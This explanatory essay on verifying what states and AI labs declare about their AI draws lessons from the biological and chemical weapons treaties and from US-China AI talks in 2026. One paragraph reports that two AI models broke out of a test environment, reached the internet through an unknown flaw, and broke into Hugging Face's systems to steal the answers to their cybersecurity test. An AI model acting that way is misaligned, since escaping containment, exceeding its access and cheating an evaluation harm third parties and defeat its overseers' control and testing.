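# Verifying what rival states and labs say their AI is for: lessons from the biological and chemical weapons treaties

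## What it means to verify a declared purpose

Verification in arms control means checking whether the parties to an agreement do what they promised. It is easiest where the agreement limits something an inspector can count, such as missile silos. Dual-use technology is much harder to verify, because the same equipment and knowledge serve both permitted and prohibited ends. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. A chemical reactor can make thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes and is one reaction away from mustard gas. A cluster of AI chips can train a model that finds software flaws, which its owner may want to repair or use to break into a foreign network. The owner can declare a purpose, but an inspector will not see whether the declaration is true by walking around the tank, the reactor or the server hall.

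Governments have faced the problem of verifying declared purposes in biology and chemistry for half a century. The chemical weapons treaty has a standing corps of inspectors, while the biological weapons treaty has none. States and AI companies now make similar claims about AI, for instance that a military system keeps a human in charge or that a lab has slowed a line of research. Rivals have good reason to doubt such claims, because they are easy to make and a false one could hide a decisive lead.

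### Existence, activity and purpose

The party making a claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. The claim may be about existence (which objects are where, and how many), activity (what those objects are doing over some period) or purpose (what the owner intends to do with the result). People often fail to distinguish these types of claim, which causes a lot of confusion about verifying AI.

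| | Existence | Activity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermenter | A large tank at a vaccine plant | Growing a dangerous bacterium | Vaccine, or weapon |
| Chemical reactor | A corrosion-resistant vessel | Making thiodiglycol | Ink, or mustard gas |
| Chip cluster | 10,000 AI chips in one hall | Training a model to find software flaws | Repairing networks, or attacking them |

Objects and activities leave physical traces: tanks have a volume, cultures contain DNA, and chips draw power and give off heat. Purpose lies in somebody's plans, so a verifier has to infer it from those objects and activities and from their context, including who pays, who controls access and where the product goes. In *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, the arms control specialist Tucker writes that because the law permits the same agents for medicine and defence that it forbids for attack,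 a judgment of compliance "may hinge on a subjective assessment of intent".

A little probability makes the difficulty exact. What an observation is worth depends on how much likelier it is if the purpose is prohibited than if it is permitted:

odds of a prohibited purpose after the observation = odds before × P(observation, if prohibited) ÷ P(observation, if permitted)

Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a vaccine plant hides a weapons programme, or odds of 1 to 9. Inspectors find large fermenters. Nearly every vaccine plant has those, and nearly every weapons plant would too, so the rival's suspicion barely changes. If the inspectors instead find a machine for filling bomb casings, which might be a hundred times likelier in a weapons plant, the odds rise to 100 to 9, a probability of about 92 percent. Dual-use equipment is, in effect,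 about equally likely to be found in either kind of plant, so much of the skill in verification lies in finding evidence that is more likely in one than in the other.

A leaked order or a defector's testimony can sometimes come close to revealing a program's purpose, and can be more useful than many site visits. But the state or lab under inspection can forge or suppress such evidence, and inspectors cannot count on getting it.

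Some activities also make their purpose almost certain. Tucker pointed out that sarin and mustard gas have no legitimate uses, whereas doctors use botulinum toxin as a drug and researchers use several other toxins as laboratory tools. An inspector who finds tonnes of sarin can be nearly sure what it is for, but a culture of *Clostridium botulinum* is little evidence of purpose either way. Most AI work is closer to the botulinum case. The same model that writes good code is useful to a bank, a hospital and a military hacking unit.

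Even activity can be hard to verify, because the evidence may disappear. Modern biopharmaceutical plants flush their tanks and pipes with hot water and germ-killing chemicals. Tucker warned that this could remove every trace of a weapons agent within hours, so inspectors arriving at short notice might find nothing conclusive. The problem is arguably worse with AI chips, because one job follows another and the main record of earlier jobs is a log that the owner controls.

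Unlike a fermenter, an AI system can also depart from its owner's purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A declaration that those chips were running a safety evaluation would have been sincere, but it would have omitted the intrusion. So even if a verifier could confirm that an owner was honest, that would not establish what the system does.

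### The two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons, and more than 180 states belong to it. It has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI, which Tucker called ineffective. The Soviet Union was a party to the treaty, but in 1979 anthrax bacteria leaked from a weapons plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and caused a serious outbreak. In about 2002, Tucker counted roughly a dozen countries that possessed or sought biological weapons, up from five when the treaty took effect, and some of them were members. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations, but the talks collapsed.

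The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy any they have. More than 190 states belong to it. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, which inspects military sites and commercial chemical plants. Both the CWC and the Biological Weapons Convention define what they ban largely by its intended purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion, so both face the problem of intent, and it does not explain the difference between them.

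### How AI systems are built and run

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers store as an ordinary computer file. The model runs on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres that supply power, cooling and fast connections between the chips.

Training sets the weights. The chips run the model on a piece of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, write software or refuse certain requests. Inference is the use of the finished model. A user types a request, and the chips compute an answer without changing the weights.

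Engineers measure the computation behind all this in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common approximation puts the cost of training at six operations per weight per token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A good AI chip from the early 2020s sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, so 10,000 of them would need about 17 days. Inference takes roughly two operations per weight for each token the model reads or writes, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for a model of this size.

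The chips are large, expensive and use a lot of electricity, which helps a verifier confirm that they exist. A verifier could also, in principle, measure their activity as the total amount of computation, but that total alone is ambiguous. The same 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be one training run or 30 trillion tokens of answers to customers, on the same chips in the same building. Training produces a file, which at two bytes per weight takes up 200 gigabytes for the example model. That fits on a portable drive, and copying it leaves nothing missing for an inspector to notice. By comparison, Tucker noted, chemical weapons matter militarily only in multi-ton quantities.

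A general model's purpose is even less fixed, because training does not determine it. Users decide the purpose through their requests, and they can change it at any time.

### Who proves and who checks

In AI the provers are mostly companies and the governments that oversee them. A lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind knows what it trained and, to some extent, how customers use it. A cloud firm, which rents out computing capacity, knows who rented how many chips and for how long. It may have to answer for its own data centres and also be the party best placed to check on a tenant, which may be foreign. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent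 computing power. A company in a third country can therefore hold evidence about a Chinese developer's activity. The verifier might be a regulator, a rival government, a rival lab or an international body, though AI has no counterpart to the OPCW.

A regulator that distrusts a company can by law demand records, question staff, impose fines and stop a product. The US government used such power in the summer of 2026. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model after officials judged its capabilities. The US and Chinese governments have no such power over labs in each other's countries.

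Distrust between states differs in kind, as well as in degree, from a regulator's distrust of a company. The state under suspicion controls the territory, the visas and the police, and its secret services may be helping to hide what the inspectors came to find. It also has reason to suspect the inspectors, since anyone who can tell what a data centre is doing can probably learn how to copy it. Inspections must also be reciprocal, which Tucker called the "golden rule" of multilateral arms control. A government that wants to inspect plants in Russia or Iran must open its own plants on the same terms, whereas a domestic regulator never has to let the company audit it.

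Both kinds of distrust can also apply to the same declaration. A government that declares something about AI to a rival is usually passing on what its companies have told it, and it may pass on a falsehood in good faith. Verification between states therefore relies on checking companies' claims within each state.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The clearest call for verification tools has come from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), which reprints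 it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, but they were a small part of the workforce. An early tally quoted by Mowshowitz put them at about 10 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its DeepMind lab. By 4 August the statement had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Congressman Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026).

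The request makes little sense without verification, although the text does not use the word. The experts' reasoning, as Nolan reported it, is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can confirm everyone has slowed. That would be hard to confirm, because a thousand copies of a coding model might be improving a shopping website or designing the next model, and counting chips or FLOP would not show which.

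The US and Chinese governments have resumed talks on AI, though little of this concerns verification. Direct talks on AI safety had stopped after a single round in May 2024. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). China's commerce ministry described a session during the September trade consultations as the first (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their Washington summit later that month, the two leaders formally established the dialogue, set the next exchange for November and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House had not defined an incident, and quotes the White House science adviser,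 Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Two days later, China's foreign ministry took nearly the opposite position, calling for the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

Lonergan's description of these measures in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) seems right: they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and are not arms control, but belong with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were meant to make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely. An alert channel works only when the sender chooses to use it. The sender can warn that a model has escaped, but the receiver can't use the channel to test a claim that no model has escaped.

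The November agenda did not go further. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi urged both countries to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither account mentions verification. Nor do they mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear from them whether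 the promised exchange took place.

The Shenzhen pledge is a fair example of the difficulty a verifier would face. A command system that waits for an officer's approval can run on the same hardware as one that does not, and the difference may be a single software setting that someone could change as soon as a war began. Five days after the summit, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how goals like this might become concrete claims that the other side can check. They group the possible methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that any arrangement acceptable to both countries still needs research and testing.

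## Why the biological weapons protocol collapsed

From 1991 to 2001, governments researched and negotiated ways to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The resulting 210-page draft protocol never entered into force, and participants have disagreed about why ever since.

### From 21 measures to a thousand brackets

The effort began at the treaty's 1991 review conference, soon after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's biological weapons. Some governments wanted to start negotiating a verification agreement at once. According to Ward's *The BWC Protocol* (2004), the United States refused because it thought verification was extraordinarily difficult at best and beyond the ability of any international body. Ward was deputy head of the US delegation for most of the later talks, so he is a well-placed but hardly neutral witness. As a compromise, the conference set up a group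 of government experts, known as VEREX, to study what verification might involve technically.

In September 1993 VEREX reported on 21 possible measures. According to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022), the experts concluded that combinations of these measures would help strengthen the treaty, but admitted that some measures relied on technology that was immature or hard to buy. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, and thinks the exercise mainly let supporters of a protocol wait until US policy changed.

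The US position changed under President Clinton. His administration still doubted that anyone could verify the ban, but it thought that a weaker agreement could deter violations by making biological work more open. A special conference in September 1994 therefore created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members of the treaty, to draft a legally binding instrument containing "possible verification measures". Its stated purpose was to strengthen the treaty's effectiveness and improve its implementation, and this choice of words mattered a great deal in 2001. Chevrier, in *A Necessary Compromise*, an article in support of the protocol, points out that the US had insisted on this wording in place of a commitment to verify compliance.

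The conference worked by consensus, so the mandate had to include something each group wanted. Western states wanted measures to promote compliance and wanted to build on the voluntary declarations members already exchanged. Russia demanded "definitions of terms and objective criteria". The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries, insisted on measures to carry out Article X, in which the treaty's members promise peaceful trade and scientific cooperation.

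The BWC Ad Hoc Group held 24 sessions in Geneva between 1995 and 2001, and about 55 states took an active part. From 1997 they worked on a "rolling text", a draft in which square brackets marked any wording that a delegation disputed. In one version in the group's records, the definition of a biological agent began with "Microorganisms [or other organisms]", and the whole definition was inside another pair of brackets. Revill and colleagues counted 1,222 opening brackets and 1,221 closing ones in the last version.

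Two of the disputes arose from Russian proposals to define terms that the convention leaves open, such as "hostile purposes", and to set quantities of each pathogen below which a state would count as compliant. Quantities are easier to check than purposes, but a state could have run a small weapons programme below the limit without fear of challenge. Ward suspected that this was Russia's aim. Other delegations objected that definitions would amend the convention outside its amendment procedure, while supporters replied that no verification mechanism could work without them.

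The other dispute was over exports. Western governments refuse to sell certain biological equipment to states they suspect of seeking biological weapons, and they coordinate their controls through the Australia Group, an informal association. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to replace this system. Ward describes a proposal that would have abolished the Australia Group and required a government to license a sale once the buyer had given assurances of peaceful use. A panel of experts could have overruled any refusal, and to defend its refusal the government would in practice have had to reveal its intelligence about the buyer.

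### What the composite text would have required

On 30 March 2001 the Group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a draft that answered every open question. Diplomats called it the composite text. It defined terms only by repeating the convention's wording. It left export decisions to national governments but required them to review and report on their controls. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes the rest of the draft as a system of declarations, visits and investigations, run by a new organisation with about 250 staff and an Executive Council of 51 member states.

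The protocol would have required each state to declare any biological weapons it had held between 1946 and the date it joined the convention, along with its biodefence work over the previous ten years. Each state would then have submitted a list of facilities every April. The list had to include all maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, but other sites, such as vaccine plants, only if they exceeded a certain size and did certain kinds of work. States would have summarised their whole biodefence programme, but the text limited the number of defence facilities they had to declare in detail and exempted the smaller ones. The declarations would have covered which facilities existed and what they did, but could not have established what the work was for.

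The organisation could have made up to 120 visits a year. Between half and three-quarters of these would have been "randomly selected transparency visits" to declared sites, meant to keep the declarations accurate. The rules favoured the host heavily:

- The host had 14 days' notice, and the team had at most four members.
- Only the host's staff could operate the cameras, and the host decided whether the team could use most other equipment.
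- No state would receive more than seven random visits a year, and no facility more than three in five years.
- Some production plants, including those where drug companies make antibiotics, were exempt at least until the protocol's first review.

A government could also invite the staff to visit and help with its paperwork or laboratories. If a declaration looked wrong, and letters and a meeting did not settle the matter, the director-general could suggest that the state offer a "clarification visit". If the state did not offer one within 21 days, the Executive Council could vote to impose it.

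Investigations were for outright suspicion of a breach. Any member could request one, and the number of votes it needed depended on what had allegedly happened and where.

| Subject of the request | When the investigation would go ahead |
|---|---|
| Use of biological weapons on the requesting state's own territory | Unless three-quarters of the Council voted to stop it |
| Use of biological weapons on another member's territory | Unless a simple majority voted to stop it |
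| Outbreak of disease on the requesting state's own territory | Unless two-thirds voted to stop it |
| Outbreak of disease on another member's territory | Only if a simple majority voted for it |
| A suspect facility | Only if a simple majority voted for it |

Under the protocol, a state could have invited investigators to its own territory fairly easily, but it would have had to win a vote to send them into a rival's laboratory. Even so, this would have been a large change, because complaints under the convention itself go to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an inquiry into itself.

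Chevrier notes that the director-general had six hours to check a request for an investigation and the Council had 24 hours to decide on it. But the state under suspicion then had up to 108 hours from notification to open the facility. That was long enough to destroy the evidence, since a modern plant can flush it away within hours. The state could also refuse to let the team take samples, and it had the final say over access under rules for managed access (negotiated limits on what inspectors see). Delay was less of a problem when investigating an outbreak, because a government cannot easily remove the evidence when sick people and animals are spread over a city.

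### The case against the text

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text, "even with changes". He rejected the whole approach, which he said the negotiators had mistakenly borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (International Information Programs, 2001), a State Department release, contains his full statement.

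Mahley's main argument was that there were too many relevant sites for any declaration to capture them all. Almost any facility that does biological work on some scale could turn to weapons work, and he estimated that the United States alone had thousands of such sites, if not tens of thousands, with the list changing all the time. The protocol's text therefore covered what he called an almost random set of facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Because most declared sites would be in rich countries with large biotechnology industries, inspectors would mostly visit the states least likely to be building weapons. The US had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

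Mahley then argued that the visits carried risks for the US, which had the largest biodefence programme of any state at the talks. If the rules exempted some defence work, a violator could use the exemption to hide banned work, but if they covered everything, the US would expose its own secrets. In testimony to Congress two weeks earlier, published by the State Department's International Information Programs as *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), he had warned that detailed declarations could give a terrorist or a hostile state "a roadmap to exploit our vulnerabilities".

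Companies faced a similar risk, because a visitor could learn something valuable just by looking around. A plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market, and the layout of its pipes and vessels may be what makes it efficient. A company could cover its equipment, but Mahley argued that this would look suspicious and invite false accusations from competitors. He ended by rejecting other delegations' demands. The US would not give up its export controls in return for a protocol, and it objected to attempts to define the convention's terms or restrict investigations of disease.

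### The replies

Three British academics, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), answered Mahley almost line by line in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. They complained that he had compared the text with perfect verification, when the real alternative was the convention on its own, with patchy voluntary declarations and no visits. They also denied that the choice of facilities was random. Negotiators had designed the criteria to catch the most relevant sites, and national surveys suggested that these criteria would cover 30 to 50 facilities in Canada, about 40 in Italy and about 50 across the five Nordic countries.

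The protocol's defenders have a convincing reply to the objection about trade secrets. The United States would have received at most seven random visits a year, while its Food and Drug Administration was making about 22,000 inspections annually. Several governments had rehearsed such visits at real plants and reported little risk. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the US had not lost any sensitive information through inspections under the chemical treaty, and that he was confident such information would be equally well protected in biology by the time a protocol came into force.

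American negotiators had asked for the limits on declaring biodefence facilities and had got them, but Mahley then cited the resulting gaps as a reason to reject the text. On exports, he was arguing against speeches by other delegations rather than the text, which required each state to regulate its transfers and contained nothing that would abolish the Australia Group.

Pearson and colleagues' defence of the protocol's effectiveness is weaker. They argued that a violator could never be sure of escaping a random visit, but it could be fairly confident of escaping one in any given year. They assumed 2,500 declared facilities worldwide and put the rate of random visits at 3.6 percent a year. If every facility were equally likely to be chosen, a site would have about a 17 percent chance of at least one visit in five years, with two weeks' warning each time. They also wrote that a state planning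 to build biological weapons would probably not join the protocol. If so, the visits would have reached only states that were already willing to comply. In *A Tough Call*, Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther similarly expected the text to improve compliance "among the willing".

In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the Harvard Sussex Program described declarations, visits and investigations as a system meant to make a government less certain that it could hide a forbidden programme. Declarations would have created much of that doubt, because a laboratory's absence from the list is evidence of weapons work only if states have a duty to declare it. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that honest states declare 95 percent of the laboratories that meet the criteria, while a state with a weapons programme declares its weapons laboratory only half the time. A qualifying laboratory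 found by a rival's intelligence service would then be ten times as likely to be missing from the list if it was for weapons.

Mahley accepted this logic for chemical plants, where he said that failure to declare would be enough to raise questions. He doubted that it could apply in biology, where a violator could work in a laboratory too small to meet the criteria for declaration. The usefulness of those criteria therefore depends largely on how large a useful weapons programme has to be. Ward thought that a single room could be enough, and that a state need not keep a stockpile, since it could take over a legitimate plant and grow the agent within days. If he was right, the criteria would have missed the programmes that mattered most, but they would have been much more useful if a serious military programme also needs testing grounds, large fermenters and hundreds of staff.

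The editorial also asked how the US would now settle its own suspicions, such as those about the Russian military laboratories at Ekaterinburg, Kirov and Sergiyev Posad that had worked on Soviet weapons. Mahley had promised "other ideas and different approaches" but described none. The editorial argued that the US would reassure other states if it routinely declared where its biodefence work was done and what kind of work it was, but that learning the same facts from a leak would alarm them.

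### Four explanations of the collapse

The claim that biology cannot be verified only partly explains the protocol's collapse. It accounts for why American doubts persisted from the first Bush administration, which raised them in 1991, through the Clinton administration, which shared them, to the second Bush administration, which acted on them. But the negotiators had agreed in 1994 on a more modest aim than verification, and Revill and colleagues note that by 2001 most Western governments had stopped using the word. The claim also does not fit the behaviour of the states under suspicion. Russia and China tried to strike out investigations of unusual outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. Governments may resist inspectors for other reasons, such as fear of harassment, but these states apparently thought that investigations could harm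 them. Mahley also thought that outbreaks gave less ambiguous evidence than visits to plants.

Another explanation is that the drug industry and the biodefence establishment blocked the protocol to protect their secrets. Revill and colleagues report that politically influential American pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial information. The protocol's text reflects their influence. Chevrier writes that the US industry favoured requiring a majority vote before a facility could be investigated, and had also asked for managed access. Secrecy cannot be the whole reason, because European governments with large drug industries accepted the text, and the US refused it despite having won most of the protections it asked for.

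Secrecy probably did more damage indirectly. Each protection for a company or a defence laboratory made the visits less likely to find anything, which gave the US less reason to accept even a small risk to its secrets. By July 2001 Mahley could object that the visits were both too weak to catch a violator and too intrusive for an innocent company. Both could be true of the same visit, because a visitor might learn how a plant makes its product so cheaply without learning whether it had made a weapon the month before.

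Many supporters of the protocol blamed the Bush administration for killing a workable deal, and the timing supports their view. On 23 and 24 July, according to Pearson and colleagues, delegates speaking for more than 50 of the 55 or so active states said that Tóth's text should be the basis for adopting a protocol that year. Mahley spoke the next day, and by 17 August the Group could not agree even on a report of its own proceedings. He had also refused to consider any changes to the text, which ruled out the usual remedy of asking for them.

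The objections, however, predated the administration. According to Ward, US agencies had fought over the protocol from 1995 to 2000. One camp wanted to follow the chemical treaty, and the other wanted only limited declarations and strong investigations. The US moved towards a mixture of the two but never led the talks. Pearson and colleagues report that of more than 450 working papers submitted to the Group, 16 came from the United States, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. Revill and colleagues add that other major powers partly shared the American concerns. A state that called the text a good basis for a decision might still not have signed it.

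Ward argues that the 1994 mandate doomed the talks. It gave Russia and the more radical non-aligned states a legitimate claim to provisions that the West could never accept, and the consensus rule gave each of them a veto. His best evidence comes from the spring of 2001. Russia said that Tóth had not met the mandate's requirement for definitions. Iran said there would be no protocol until the members had resolved the question of exports. On 4 May China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called on the Group to return to the rolling text, which still had disputed passages in brackets. Ward thinks the American refusal only pre-empted an impasse that was coming anyway, and gave other governments a convenient scapegoat.

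Ward's account explains why six years of work had left so many brackets, which the other explanations do not. But the evidence does not show that failure was inevitable, as he claims. He saw a "train wreck" coming in that spring session, whereas Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reported that it ended "with applause and some sense of accomplishment". If more than 50 of about 55 states did back the text in July, some of the seven from May must have come to support it, or at least let a regional group speak for them. Ward also concedes that China and others had attacked the chairman's draft in the talks on chemical weapons and on nuclear tests, and had then settled for concessions. He believed the dissatisfaction in 2001 was far deeper, and it may have been, but the US rejected the text before Russia, China or Iran had to choose between accepting it and taking the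 blame for its failure.

Most plausibly, agreement in 2001 was unlikely but possible, and the US ended the chance of it. The American decision determined when and how the talks collapsed, but the mandate and the consensus rule had left them fragile enough for one state to end. Technical difficulty contributed to both the decision and the fragility, since no one could promise a sceptical government that the protocol would catch a determined violator.

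### The attempt to start again

The anthrax attacks in the United States in autumn 2001 did not revive the protocol. At the review conference that November, US Under Secretary of State John Bolton said the protocol would have offered violators a "safe harbor". *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) lists the alternatives President Bush had already proposed, including national criminal laws against biological weapons, a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and a code of conduct for scientists. A government could adopt most of these without opening any of its laboratories to foreigners.

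The Ad Hoc Group has not met since August 2001, although its mandate remains legally in force. Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when a review conference created a Working Group to strengthen the convention. The Working Group's mandate allows for "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026), and compliance and verification is one of its seven topics. To accommodate states that still wanted the old protocol, the conference added that the new group does not replace the Ad Hoc Group, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

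The convention had only three permanent staff in 2022, and specialists disagree about whether its members should try again for something like Tóth's text. Dando and Whitby (2025) think an effective treaty will probably need declarations, visits and inspections, though they do not expect an opportunity for one soon. Revill and colleagues doubt that the old model is still the right goal. They would begin with a second VEREX, which could look at newer tools such as microbial forensics (tracing a microbe's origin from its genes and other features) and the analysis of public data. They would also write clearer procedures for raising a suspicion, since even the best technology is of little use if nobody has agreed when to apply it.

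The Working Group also decides by consensus, and some of the old disputes have come back. Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for two decades, followed the session of 17 to 21 August 2026 day by day in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of the session, 93.5 percent of the draft report's text was agreed or provisionally agreed, but under the rules every agreed paragraph lapses if the members cannot agree on the whole report. Guthrie thought the hardest remaining issue was probably trade restrictions, which had also divided the Ad Hoc Group. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and a week before this one their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the convention.

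Delegations made progress in August on the passage about compliance and verification. The US delegation had questioned the phrase "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. A small group led by the Netherlands then found wording for most of the disputed points, partly by borrowing from the convention's list of prohibitions. But the wording only covers what a further, open-ended working group should discuss, so adopting all of it would not give inspectors the right to enter laboratories.

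In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work. AI could plausibly help to compare declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and to identify laboratories that should be questioned. But it would need data that states now supply only voluntarily, if at all, and governments that distrust American inspectors have little reason to accept the findings of an American model. The proposal also does not specify who may send inspectors once the system has flagged a site, an issue Tóth tried to settle with his voting rules.

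The Working Group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December, ahead of a review conference in 2027. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance. Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, had warned them in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

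## How the chemical weapons treaty came to have working inspections

Each year OPCW inspectors make routine visits to about 200 chemical plants around the world, even though nobody has accused the owners of wrongdoing. Governments took about twenty years to agree to these inspections, and for most of that time their talks looked no more promising than the later talks on biological weapons.

### How governments reached agreement

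Until the late 1960s, diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together. They then separated the two, on a British proposal, because governments were ready to give up biological weapons, which seemed too unpredictable for a battlefield, but not yet chemical ones. On chemical weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention only committed its members to keep negotiating. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru 2006) includes several accounts of what followed, one of them by Ralf Trapp, an OPCW official.

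Trapp describes the talks of the 1970s as exploratory. The United States and the Soviet Union held separate talks on banning nerve agents, which failed. By the early 1980s the United States was developing binary shells, which mix two less toxic chemicals in flight, and the Soviet Union was developing a new family of nerve agents called Novichoks. Yet in 1984 the US vice-president, George Bush, took a draft treaty to Geneva that included challenge inspections at any time and place. Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* that this proposal shocked other governments, because states had until then monitored arms control from outside, with satellites and spies. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of challenge inspections in 1987. From 1988 the two powers were inspecting each other's missile sites under a nuclear treaty, so military inspections were no longer new when the chemical talks reached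 the details.

A ban that covered only army depots would have achieved little, because commercial plants can make the ingredients for chemical weapons. Chemical companies began to take an active part in the treaty talks in 1986. Western firms had sold Iraq some of the ingredients for the gas it was using against Iran, and the industry did not want the public to associate it with poison gas. It also wanted rules that protected its trade and its secrets. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries publicly backed a complete ban.

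From 1988, governments tested the draft treaty at their own factories and military sites. In these national trial inspections, officials acted as inspectors, tried to check a plant against a declaration, and reported the problems to the negotiators in Geneva, who adjusted the draft procedures as the reports came in. Delegations that had disagreed about the value of visits came closer to agreement. British rehearsals at secret military sites also helped to produce the treaty's rules on managed access. The negotiators of the biological protocol also had some rehearsals to draw on, but much less shared experience of this kind.

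The end of the Cold War then removed the largest political obstacle. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. Iraq made the subject urgent. It had killed Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja in 1988, and coalition troops had to prepare for a chemical attack in the Gulf War of 1991. In May 1991 Bush, by then president, stopped insisting that the US keep the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, and that it keep 2 percent of its stockpile until every state able to make such weapons had joined. Other governments would have had little reason to open their factories to inspectors under a treaty that let its main sponsor keep chemical weapons.

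Even so, the draft had many disputed passages at the start of 1992. Australia circulated a complete compromise text in March. The German chairman of the talks, Adolf von Wagner, then proposed his own text, and the negotiators submitted the result to the full Conference on Disarmament in September. Tóth also tried a chairman's text for the biological protocol nine years later. The approach worked in 1992 because the large powers wanted a treaty badly enough to compromise, and Trapp recalls that they reached some of the agreements only in the last few weeks.

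### Which plants have to declare themselves

The treaty forbids any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. But inspectors need to know where to go, so the negotiators drew up three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the weapons agents and a few chemicals one step away from becoming them. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more civilian uses, and industry often makes those on Schedule 3 in very large quantities. The negotiators also added a fourth category for plants that make a lot of almost any other organic chemical, because much of their equipment could also be used to make weapons.

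The thresholds below are yearly amounts for one site.

| Category | Examples | Declaration required above | Open to inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams | Any declared amount |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
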